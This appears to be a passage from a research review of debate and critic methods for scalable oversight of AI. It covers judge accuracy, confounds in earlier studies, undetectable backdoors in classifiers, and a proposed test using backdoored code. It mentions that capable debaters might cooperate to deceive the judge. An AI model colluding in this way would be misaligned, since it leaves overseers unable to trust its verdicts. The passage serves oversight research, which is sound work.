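Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Panels of models didn't reliably do better. In panels without diverse judges, those in the minority abandoned an initially right answer more often than they corrected an initially wrong one.

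### Telling the sources of gain apart

Many earlier experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped in that setting, but Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave weaker judges the same information as the debaters on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found smaller gains. Comparing debates in which the judge can and can't read the text shows how much of the benefit comes from the debaters' extra access.

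The choice of comparison can exaggerate the benefit of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these studies often compared debate with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points in debates but brought no such gain with a single adviser. The 2026 experiments on code and logic let the adviser choose an answer, which is a fairer test.

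A critic's greater ability is easier to demonstrate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's critics caught many more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The reviewers could read the same code and spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but they sometimes lacked the knowledge they needed. Newer studies also measure whether a critique leads the judge to the right verdict, and some train the solver and critic against each other.

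To isolate the effect of the exchange, an experiment would have to compare the debate with the critic's own verdict, giving both the same information and amount of computation. None of these studies does all of that. Kenton and colleagues came close by using the true answers to train their critic in two roles. It learned to classify solutions accurately by itself but made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth, so it would probably have been more useful as an auditor than as a debater.

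### Errors that a capable reader could find

A capable reader or an ordinary test could find all these errors. *SPC* (2025) uses such a test to decide what counts as an error. One model alters a step in a correct solution, and another repeatedly tries to finish the solution from both versions of the step. The alteration counts as an error if at least 75% of the attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. Snoogle's backdoors would not count under this test, because the classifier works normally until someone submits a trigger.

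*FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that research on oversight needs flawed solutions in which experts have identified and checked the errors. Experts can do this for a proof, but only whoever planted an undetectable backdoor could identify and check it.

No published study appears to have tested debaters on a provably undetectable backdoor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes a debate and a separate game about backdoored code. It also warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would leave no honest opponent.

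The Python classifiers of Collins and colleagues would allow a direct test, because the researchers have the keys and can check every verdict. Efficient debaters might succeed on a small classifier, but the theorem implies that they would fail on a large one. The existing experiments can't replace this test, because finding a bug in an ordinary program doesn't involve overcoming any cryptography, and a critic that misses the bug may just be too weak. Guan and Hou, whose small models failed to learn prover-estimator debate, recommend adding deliberately hidden flaws only after training works on ordinary questions.
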